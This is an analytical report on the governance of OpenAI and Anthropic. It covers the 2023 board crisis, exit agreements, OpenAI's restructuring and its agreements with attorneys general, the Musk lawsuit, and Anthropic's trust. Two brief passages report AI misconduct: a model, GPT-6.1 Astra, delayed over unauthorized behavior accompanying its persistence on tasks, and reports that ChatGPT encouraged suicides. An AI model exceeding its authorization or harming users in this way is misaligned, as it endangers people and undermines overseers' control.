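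Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". This was a serious misjudgment, because a board that dismisses a chief executive cannot make other employees stay. Most of OpenAI's value was in the knowledge of its researchers and engineers, who could take that knowledge to Microsoft within days.

The charity also had no money of its own to keep the company going. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's capital and computing power, would eventually invest about $13 billion, and had rights to its technology. Nadella testified that Microsoft's position would have survived a collapse of OpenAI. The charity would have kept legal control of a company with few staff and no obvious source of funds.

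In principle, the directors could have accepted OpenAI's collapse. When executives told them that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. She had a point, since a charity set up to benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a business that it thinks is doing harm. But the directors had not publicly accused OpenAI of doing harm. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but thought she was wrong at the time. OpenAI's collapse would also have done little for safety if its staff had carried on the same work at Microsoft, where the charity had no say.

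### Was the structure to blame?

Some people close to the crisis blame the directors. Nadella called their handling of it "amateur city". WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable and did not warn important stakeholders, make a full inquiry or let Altman respond to their concerns. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Murati wanted Altman back partly because she thought the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

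Sutskever's testimony supports this criticism. He called the process "rushed" and the board "inexperienced". His memo named people the directors might want to interview, but he never discussed with the directors whether to interview them. Asked why he had not spoken to witnesses himself, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." A better-prepared board could have interviewed the witnesses, hired its own lawyers to investigate, found a successor willing to defend the decision, and published its reasons, so on this view the dismissal was not a fair test of the nonprofit structure.

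The directors made avoidable mistakes, and a better process might have won over some of the staff. But secrecy had a purpose, because if Sutskever was right about Altman, an open inquiry would have given Altman weeks to rally employees and investors. He managed to do that in a weekend anyway. Better preparation would not have removed the pending share sale or Microsoft's ability to hire all the staff. It seems likely that the directors' mistakes made their defeat quick, and that their dependence on Microsoft and the staff left them little chance to recover.

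The directors who dismissed Altman won some concessions. Their resistance kept D'Angelo on the board and Altman off it for several months, and led to an investigation. After the investigation, the board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. OpenAI replaced the capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation in 2025, but the nonprofit's directors still need reliable information from inside the company.

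### The silence of insiders

In May 2024, two months after OpenAI announced the hotline, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it or reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the promise could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, although he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

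Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. The power was therefore part of the company's formal rules, not an error in a form letter, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise.

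OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which gave them a financial reason to keep the company growing while they worked there. The exit agreements also gave them a reason to keep quiet after they left, because they risked losing that equity if they spoke out. This threat could silence people even if OpenAI never carried it out. Former employees would otherwise have been among the best sources of independent information for the board, regulators and the public.

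Anthropic had also put promises not to criticize the company into some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that this conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

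The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- to let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

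OpenAI responded that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline. The company ran that hotline itself, so it met only part of the second request, which also called for a way to reach people outside OpenAI. All four commitments would have been voluntary. Employees had no general legal right to warn the public about AI risks, though lawmakers later began to write narrower protections into AI safety laws.

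## OpenAI's restructuring and its agreements with two attorneys general

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the charity, could have sued to block the plan. After months of talks, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and both officials agreed not to oppose the rest of the restructuring.

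### How the plan changed

Under the first plan, a public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness".

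Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that a well-funded nonprofit on the side would give the PBC too much freedom to become a "normal company". In April 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign that a former OpenAI employee helped organize, urged both attorneys general to stop the restructuring.

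OpenAI lobbied the attorneys general too. It told California's office that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit's control, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Luigi Zingales, a University of Chicago business professor, doubted this explanation because the existing structure still let investors earn up to 100 times their money.

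On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to "civic leaders" and its discussions with the two attorneys general. The business would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC), and ordinary stock would replace its capped-profit structure. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

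When OpenAI valued the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* still urged the attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, to reject the plan. In September 2025, the two wrote to OpenAI's board about reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. They told the board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this requirement. On October 28, both announced that they would not object to the revised plan, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the same day.

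### What the charity gained and gave up

OpenAI restructured through a recapitalization, exchanging its owners' old financial claims for new ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Whether this exchange was good for the charity depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly owned only about 2% of the equity, but it was also entitled to all profits above the investors' caps. If OpenAI never reached those caps, the 2% would be worth about $10 billion at the company's valuation of about $500 billion at the time of the deal, far less than the new stake.

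The comparison reverses if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders imagined, because the nonprofit would have received more under the profit caps than from a 26% stake. Obsolete describes a scenario, drawn from estimates by the economist Anton Korinek, in which the company becomes worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority. A 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. OpenAI designed the caps for this kind of outcome. Greg Brockman, its president, had written that in such a case "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

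Obsolete argues that investors would have had little reason to remove the caps unless they saw a real chance of reaching them. They may also have wanted simpler shares they could sell on a stock exchange. Either way, the public lost its claim to most of the profits in the scenario where those profits would be largest.

As partial compensation, the Foundation received a warrant, a right to receive additional shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the higher the price goes. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) criticizes OpenAI for disclosing neither the full terms of the warrant nor the details of the old profit caps, so outsiders cannot work out whether the exchange was fair. Delaware did hire its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to analyze the deal.

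The charity also lost the right to decide not to sell AGI, which is hard to price. It had this right because OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The new agreements give the nonprofit no such right, apart from its powers over safety and the company's board.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement between Bonta's office and the nonprofit. In Delaware's Statement of No Objection, Jennings decided not to oppose the restructuring, on condition that OpenAI keeps a very similar list of commitments. Not For Private Gain counts 20 requirements in all, and the table covers the most important ones.

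| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What an attorney general can enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them and can remove them | The Foundation's powers, and its directors' duty to use them for the mission |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission | The requirement itself, which is also in the company's certificate of incorporation |
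| Safety and Security Committee | It stays under the Foundation and can halt a release | The committee's power, but a failure to use it only if this breaches the directors' duties |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, have no seat on the company's board | The number and the deadline |
| Independent directors | They form a majority of the company's board | The majority, though the company's board judges who is independent |
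| OpenAI's Charter | The company publishes it as the principles it will follow | Publication, but probably not each principle |
| Major changes | The attorneys general receive advance notice | The notice, but not a veto |

The California memorandum's terms apply only to its parties, so members of the public cannot use it to enforce any of these commitments. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. An employee or user who thinks OpenAI has broken a promise can complain to an attorney general, who may decide not to act. Stockholders with large enough holdings might be able to sue over the clause on safety decisions because it is in the company's certificate of incorporation, but they have little financial reason to.

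#### Appointing and removing directors

According to Not For Private Gain, the certificate lets stockholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors. Stockholders need a two-thirds vote to remove a director and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. That percentage will fall if the company issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks as a result.

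The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, which its own board may give up. California's attorney general would receive notice of a change of control and could sue if the directors had breached their duty to the mission, but the memorandum does not require the state's consent.

#### What counts as a safety decision

The rule that puts the mission first applies only to safety and security issues. The ordinary PBC duty applies to everything else, so the rule's reach depends on how broadly safety and security are defined. The rule covers all decisions of the Safety and Security Committee, but Not For Private Gain criticizes it for not explicitly covering other conflicts between money and mission, such as lobbying against a law.

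Even on safety questions, a director could argue that commercial success serves the mission. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of both boards in *Built to benefit everyone*, said that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's shares will be worth, and that the Foundation will spend the money on philanthropy. The memorandum forbids directors to weigh stockholders' financial interests on safety questions, but the Foundation, the largest charitable stockholder, shares the company's mission. A court might reject this argument, but nobody has tested it.

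#### Notice and remedies

The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its own special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all material facts. Bonta's office can hire experts to study the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Three weeks is short for a transaction this complicated, but it gives the state a chance to ask a court to intervene before the change takes effect.

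OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law alone would not require. Senior company officials must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Directors who serve on both boards must attend annual training on the duties they owe to each.

The memorandum sets no fine for breaking these promises. The attorney general would have to ask the court for a remedy, or use the state's general powers over charities. OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, though, because both sides must consent in writing to end the agreement. Bonta also conditioned his decision not to object on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information. A serious falsehood could in theory reopen the whole deal, but a judge would probably hesitate to unwind it after investors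 had put in another $122 billion.

Enforcement also depends on elected officials. Obsolete recounts a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the restructuring failed, although Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. The memorandum includes a promise to keep both headquarters in the state. Both states continued to scrutinize OpenAI after the agreements. In 2026, California sued the company and Delaware served it with a subpoena.

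### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI tests, secures and releases its models. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets the limits in OpenAI's own safety policy. The committee belongs to the Foundation but the company builds the models, so the memorandum also requires a contract between the two that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security. A board resolution from September 2024 defines the committee's powers in full, but it was not public when Not For Private Gain assessed the agreements.

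Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He may attend all of the company's board meetings but cannot vote, and he receives the same information as its directors. This is an improvement on 2022, when two of the nonprofit's directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. But Kolter still relies on executives to inform the board, so if they hide something from the company's directors, he will probably not see it either.

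When the agreements took effect, the committee's three other members sat on the company's board, according to Fortune (2025). One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Altman had left the committee in 2024. Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

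OpenAI has held models back since then. In August 2026 it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because its tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3, with stronger protections, after OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the critical level.

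Later that month OpenAI delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont's report does not mention the committee.

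The committee is therefore not publicly known to have stopped or delayed any release. It may have done so in private, managers may have acted early because they expected it to object, or it may have approved everything they proposed. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive or a delegate ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. Not For Private Gain questions whether part-time directors can supervise this work without full-time staff and outside experts. It calls on the attorneys general to demand records, written at the time, of the committee's important decisions, so that they can check its work without making its discussions public.

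### The first year

In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the second of its required directors who do not sit on the company's board. The new director, Paul Christiano, had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in the same field. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and observes the company's board without a vote. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation announced that he would recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

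His appointment left nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards. Two of the nine, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics in October 2026, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". It called the arrangement a structural conflict of interest because the same people must protect the mission and try to increase the company's value.

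The critics also pointed to directors' outside investments. They wrote that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, a business partner of OpenAI. These interests do not prove that anyone acted improperly, and OpenAI classes every Foundation director on its published list except Altman as independent. But the memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its own members are independent, so the board controls how strictly the promise of an independent majority is applied.

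The memorandum has no clause requiring proper staffing of the Safety and Security Committee, although the report card treats this as a requirement. The report card's complaint that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in about two years is therefore a reason to worry about the committee's support, but not in itself evidence of a breach.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of December 1, 2026, on the OpenAI Foundation's latest tax filing. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in company shares and rights to another $26.8 billion. Those holdings have almost certainly gained value since, because investors have valued OpenAI more highly in 2026.

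The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, roughly 0.025% of its year-end assets. By then it had owned the shares for only two months, and it could not easily sell them. Taylor has since spoken of spending $1 billion in 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy, and the Foundation has committed $25 billion over an unspecified period to curing diseases and reducing the risks of AI. US tax law requires private foundations to pay out a share of their assets every year. Public charities have more freedom, and Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains why the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as one.

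### Stronger than the first plan, weaker than the old rules

Critics and defenders of the deal often compare it with different alternatives. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that it protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. Not For Private Gain agrees that it is a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. The campaign still considers the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission, because the nonprofit used to control the whole business and had no duty to balance its purpose against profit.

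The attorneys general defend the result as good for the public. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the commitments will ensure "the ongoing primacy" of the nonprofit's safety mission. Bonta said that California had secured concessions to ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose. Taylor called the new structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

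OpenAI defends the overlapping boards by saying that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success moving together and "avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, since a separate board would know less about the company and might clash with it, as happened in 2023. But the Foundation's right to replace the company's directors means little if those directors would have to vote to remove themselves. Aprill doubts that people on both boards can stay focused on the charity, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

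Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, thinks that the directors' legal duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap, because the attorneys general can enforce it. This is probably the best argument for the deal. In 2023 the nonprofit had broader formal powers, but no official had a signed list of specific promises to check. Now an attorney general can demand an annual report, notice of a merger or the appointment of a missing director without first proving that the board breached its duty to humanity.

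The agreements do less to address the pressures that defeated the board in 2023. OpenAI's staff could still leave for a competitor, and the Foundation's assets are almost entirely shares in the company it may need to restrain. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose about $7 billion on the shares it held at the end of 2025. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public listing in June 2026. A listing could make it easier for the Foundation to sell some of its shares and depend less on OpenAI's value.

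## Musk v. OpenAI and the question of who may enforce a charity's mission

Members of the public cannot enforce OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general. Elon Musk, who had given the charity tens of millions of dollars, sued to enforce its mission. The case reached trial in the spring of 2026. It failed because Musk had filed it too late, and no one ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

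### Who can sue on humanity's behalf

A plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. A customer who loses money when a builder breaks a contract plainly has standing, but it is harder to find someone who does when a charity strays from its purpose. Under the traditional rule, donors cannot sue over how a charity uses their money because they have given it away. Humanity, which OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit, cannot sue either.

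That leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, who may choose not to act. The office supervises many charities with a limited staff, and a case against a rich organization can take years. The limit on who may sue still has a purpose, since a charity that anyone could sue might spend its donations on lawyers.

California has relaxed the rule that only the attorney general may sue to enforce a charity's mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, traced the change in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, reproduced by FindLaw. In *Holt* (1964), the state's supreme court let people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, sue alongside the attorney general because it thought leaving all enforcement to one official was impractical. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor who had funded a professorship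 in heart and chest surgery sue the UCLA Foundation. The gift's terms required the money to go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions.

Legal scholars also came to accept some suits by donors. Under the 1959 version of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that American judges often follow, donors could not sue. Under the 2012 version, they can if their gift created a charitable trust, meaning a legal duty to use the assets only for the charitable purpose for which the donor gave them. A gift for a hospital's general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for medical research at the hospital does. Musk therefore had to show that he gave to OpenAI for a specific purpose.

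### The rulings before trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He filed the current case, number 4:24-cv-04722, in federal court that August. By November it had grown to 26 claims, and his AI company xAI and the former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis had joined him. The complaint listed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because he had not answered a request to join as a plaintiff. Bonta later declined to join, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

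Musk asked the judge to stop OpenAI's planned conversion while the case was pending, and she refused in March 2025. She noted in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Musk had only emails, not a contract or gift document with conditions, and called his chances of proving a trust "a toss-up". But she also said that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would do "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered an early trial.

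The same order dismissed a claim that OpenAI's leaders had made deals in their own financial interest. California law reserves that claim for the attorney general, a charity's current directors, officers and members, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. Musk and Zilis had left OpenAI and had no such authorization.

OpenAI tried to end the rest of the case in January 2026. It argued that Musk had given up any rights by donating through intermediaries, mostly donor-advised funds. These are accounts at a sponsoring charity, which owns the money while the donor advises where it should go. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument because it would leave a large share of charitable gifts with no donor able to enforce them. She held that Musk had standing both as the trust's creator and through a special interest in it. She sent the question of whether a trust existed to trial because it depended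 on disputed facts.

The trial judge's ruling on standing is the most useful part of the case for future donors, but other courts need not follow her reading of California law.

### Two accounts of the promise

The March 2025 order put Musk's donations at more than $44 million. By January 2026 the judge put the total at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office rent. Musk said he gave the money on the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source, meaning it would publish its technology for others to use.

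Musk's evidence began in 2015, when Altman asked him for $30 million over five years and Musk answered that governance was "critical", according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. In September 2017, while the founders were arguing over how to raise more money, Musk told them to start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

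The private notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped Musk most. After a meeting with Musk in November 2017, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp is commonly a for-profit company with a public purpose). He also thought it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him". The notes show serious doubt about what the founders were telling Musk, but not a settled plan, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit company until 16 months later.

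OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the gifts came with no conditions, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's witnesses said that Musk had supported a for-profit company as long as he controlled it, had tried to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and had left when the others refused. The defense pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared the business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

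### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach through its investments. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit structure, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations, about 3,500 times what he had given.

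Judge Gonzalez Rogers had split the trial into liability and remedies phases and given the jury only an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reported. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding, which she said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported, and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

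The jury therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether anyone had broken it. It also did not rule on OpenAI's defense that Musk's own conduct, including his efforts to hire away its staff, barred his claims.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on such an appeal is publicly known. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date when the deadline for suing passed was a question of fact, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Appeals courts are generally reluctant to overturn findings of fact.

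Some of Musk's other claims survived the verdict. The judge had set aside his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft for a possible second phase, along with OpenAI's counterclaims against him. In July 2026 she issued an order that could let the antitrust claims go ahead (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims concern competition between AI companies, so a win for Musk would not settle what OpenAI owes to its mission.

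### Time limits and gradual change

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, starting when he discovered the alleged wrong or should have discovered it. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so his claim was too late if he knew or should have known enough about it before August 2021. The table draws mainly on the January 2026 ruling, as published on FindLaw.

| Date | What changed at OpenAI | What Musk knew or did |
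| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2018 | Altman drafted terms for a for-profit company | Received the draft and did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the company, and later moved its staff and nearly all its intellectual property there | Received a draft announcement, and asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with a right to as much as $20 billion in profits | Microsoft announced the investment publicly |
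| September 2020 | Press reports said Microsoft had an exclusive license to the GPT-3 model | Wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", and made his last payment |
| **August 2021** | **Cut-off for the three-year limit** | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion | Said that only this deal revealed the full extent of the breach |

In September 2020, 11 months before the cut-off, Musk publicly made much the same complaint as in his lawsuit. This is hard to reconcile with his account, and it gave the jury good grounds for its finding.

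Musk's argument had some basis, though. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit". The ruling found no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was (above $250 billion) or that OpenAI was moving nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. The 2023 deal also changed the terms. Microsoft could at first receive up to $60 billion, but this limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, reaching about $370 billion after ten increases.

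If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that its nonprofit still controlled the business and that profits were capped. By 2024 the change in mission was much easier to prove, but the deadline for suing had passed. The discovery rule helps donors who aren't told about a change, but it does little for a donor who sees each change and hopes it will be the last. People who care about a charity's mission may therefore have to sue over the first doubtful change, when their evidence is weakest and a lawsuit does the most damage to their relationship with the charity.

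### Whether the failure exposed a gap

OpenAI regards the suit as an attack by a competitor. Musk founded xAI in 2023, about a year before he first sued. In February 2025, while he was asking the court to block any transfer of OpenAI's assets to a for-profit, he and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for all of those assets. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said the offer weakened his claim of irreparable harm. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "sham bid" and part of a campaign of harassment. The judge let the counterclaims proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025), but no court is known to have decided whether they are true.

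xAI also sued OpenAI separately for allegedly stealing trade secrets. A different judge dismissed that case in June 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), and xAI has appealed.

On this view, the failure of Musk's suit left no gap in enforcement. Time limits exist partly to stop people from saving up a grievance until it becomes useful, which is what OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accused Musk of doing. The Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Goldman quotes, wrote during the trial that most legal analysts thought the case weak and that he had long assumed "the lawsuit itself was the whole point". Two attorneys general also represented the public, reviewing the restructuring and obtaining concessions that Musk never won.

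This argument is more persuasive about Musk than about the law. The attorneys general negotiated with OpenAI and did not ask a court whether it had broken its duties between 2019 and 2023. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, describe the verdict as a statement "about timing, not purpose" and think it shows how hard it is to rely on private people to enforce a nonprofit's obligations.

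That difficulty may help explain why the person who sued OpenAI was a rival. A plaintiff needed to have made a large gift with arguable conditions and to have enough money to sue two of the world's richest companies. Few people meet both requirements, and those who do are likely to have business interests of their own. A small donor without such interests would probably have had no trust to enforce.

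The suit made public Brockman's notes, the movement of staff and technology out of the nonprofit, and much of what is known about Altman's dismissal in 2023. It also revealed a 2018 email in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Attorneys general can demand such documents too, but they can settle a case without publishing them.

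It is harder to tell whether the suit changed what OpenAI did. The company dropped its plan to end nonprofit control two months after the judge's warning in March 2025, but it credited civic leaders and its talks with the attorneys general for the decision.

The public learned much less from the trial about whether OpenAI's models were safe. Each side accused the other of neglecting safety, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from presenting evidence on it and would not let the lawyers answer the jurors' questions about it. She found it ironic that Musk was building a for-profit company "in the exact space" he called dangerous. She said a court might one day hear a case about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial".

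## Anthropic's trust, founder shares and stock market listing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. They made it a public benefit corporation (PBC) and designed a trust, rather than a controlling charity like OpenAI's, that would eventually choose most of its directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic. When the company went public in November 2026, the founders also received a special share that gives them a majority of the votes on most other matters. How firmly Anthropic is bound to its mission now depends largely on how the trust's power to choose directors interacts with the founders' voting power.

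### What the trust is for

In 2023, Anthropic argued that being a public benefit corporation (PBC) was not enough. The law lets a PBC's directors weigh the public's interests against profit, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. People who might be harmed by an AI system often have no contract with the company and no way to charge it for the risk. Anthropic argued that AI might create such harms, which economists call externalities, on an unprecedented scale, so it wanted most of its directors to answer to someone besides investors.

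Anthropic called the Long-Term Benefit Trust "a different kind of stockholder". The trust holds Class T stock, which has almost no financial value but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere in ordinary business. It was thinking of extreme events, and gave the example of ensuring that the company's leaders have a reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first.

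Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of beneficiaries, as its designers explain (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The aim is the same as the company's, so the trustees must see that Anthropic pursues both profit and its mission. If they break the trust's rules, the company can go to court, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough.

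Anthropic's trust is legally valid and has real powers, but only insiders and investors, not the public, can make it carry out its duties. Its designers used a Delaware statute for trusts whose purposes are not charitable, so no attorney general supervises it as one would a charity. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit.

The trust is designed to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since chosen new ones, which they must consult the company's directors and chief executive before doing. Each trustee serves for one year so that the others regularly reconsider whether to keep them. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' secrets. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions. These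 include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

### From one director to a majority

The trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It said that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that starting gradually would leave room to correct mistakes.

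Anthropic raised the money quickly, and in November 2024 the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an AI Lab Watch post based on a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware. The trust was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce that director, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

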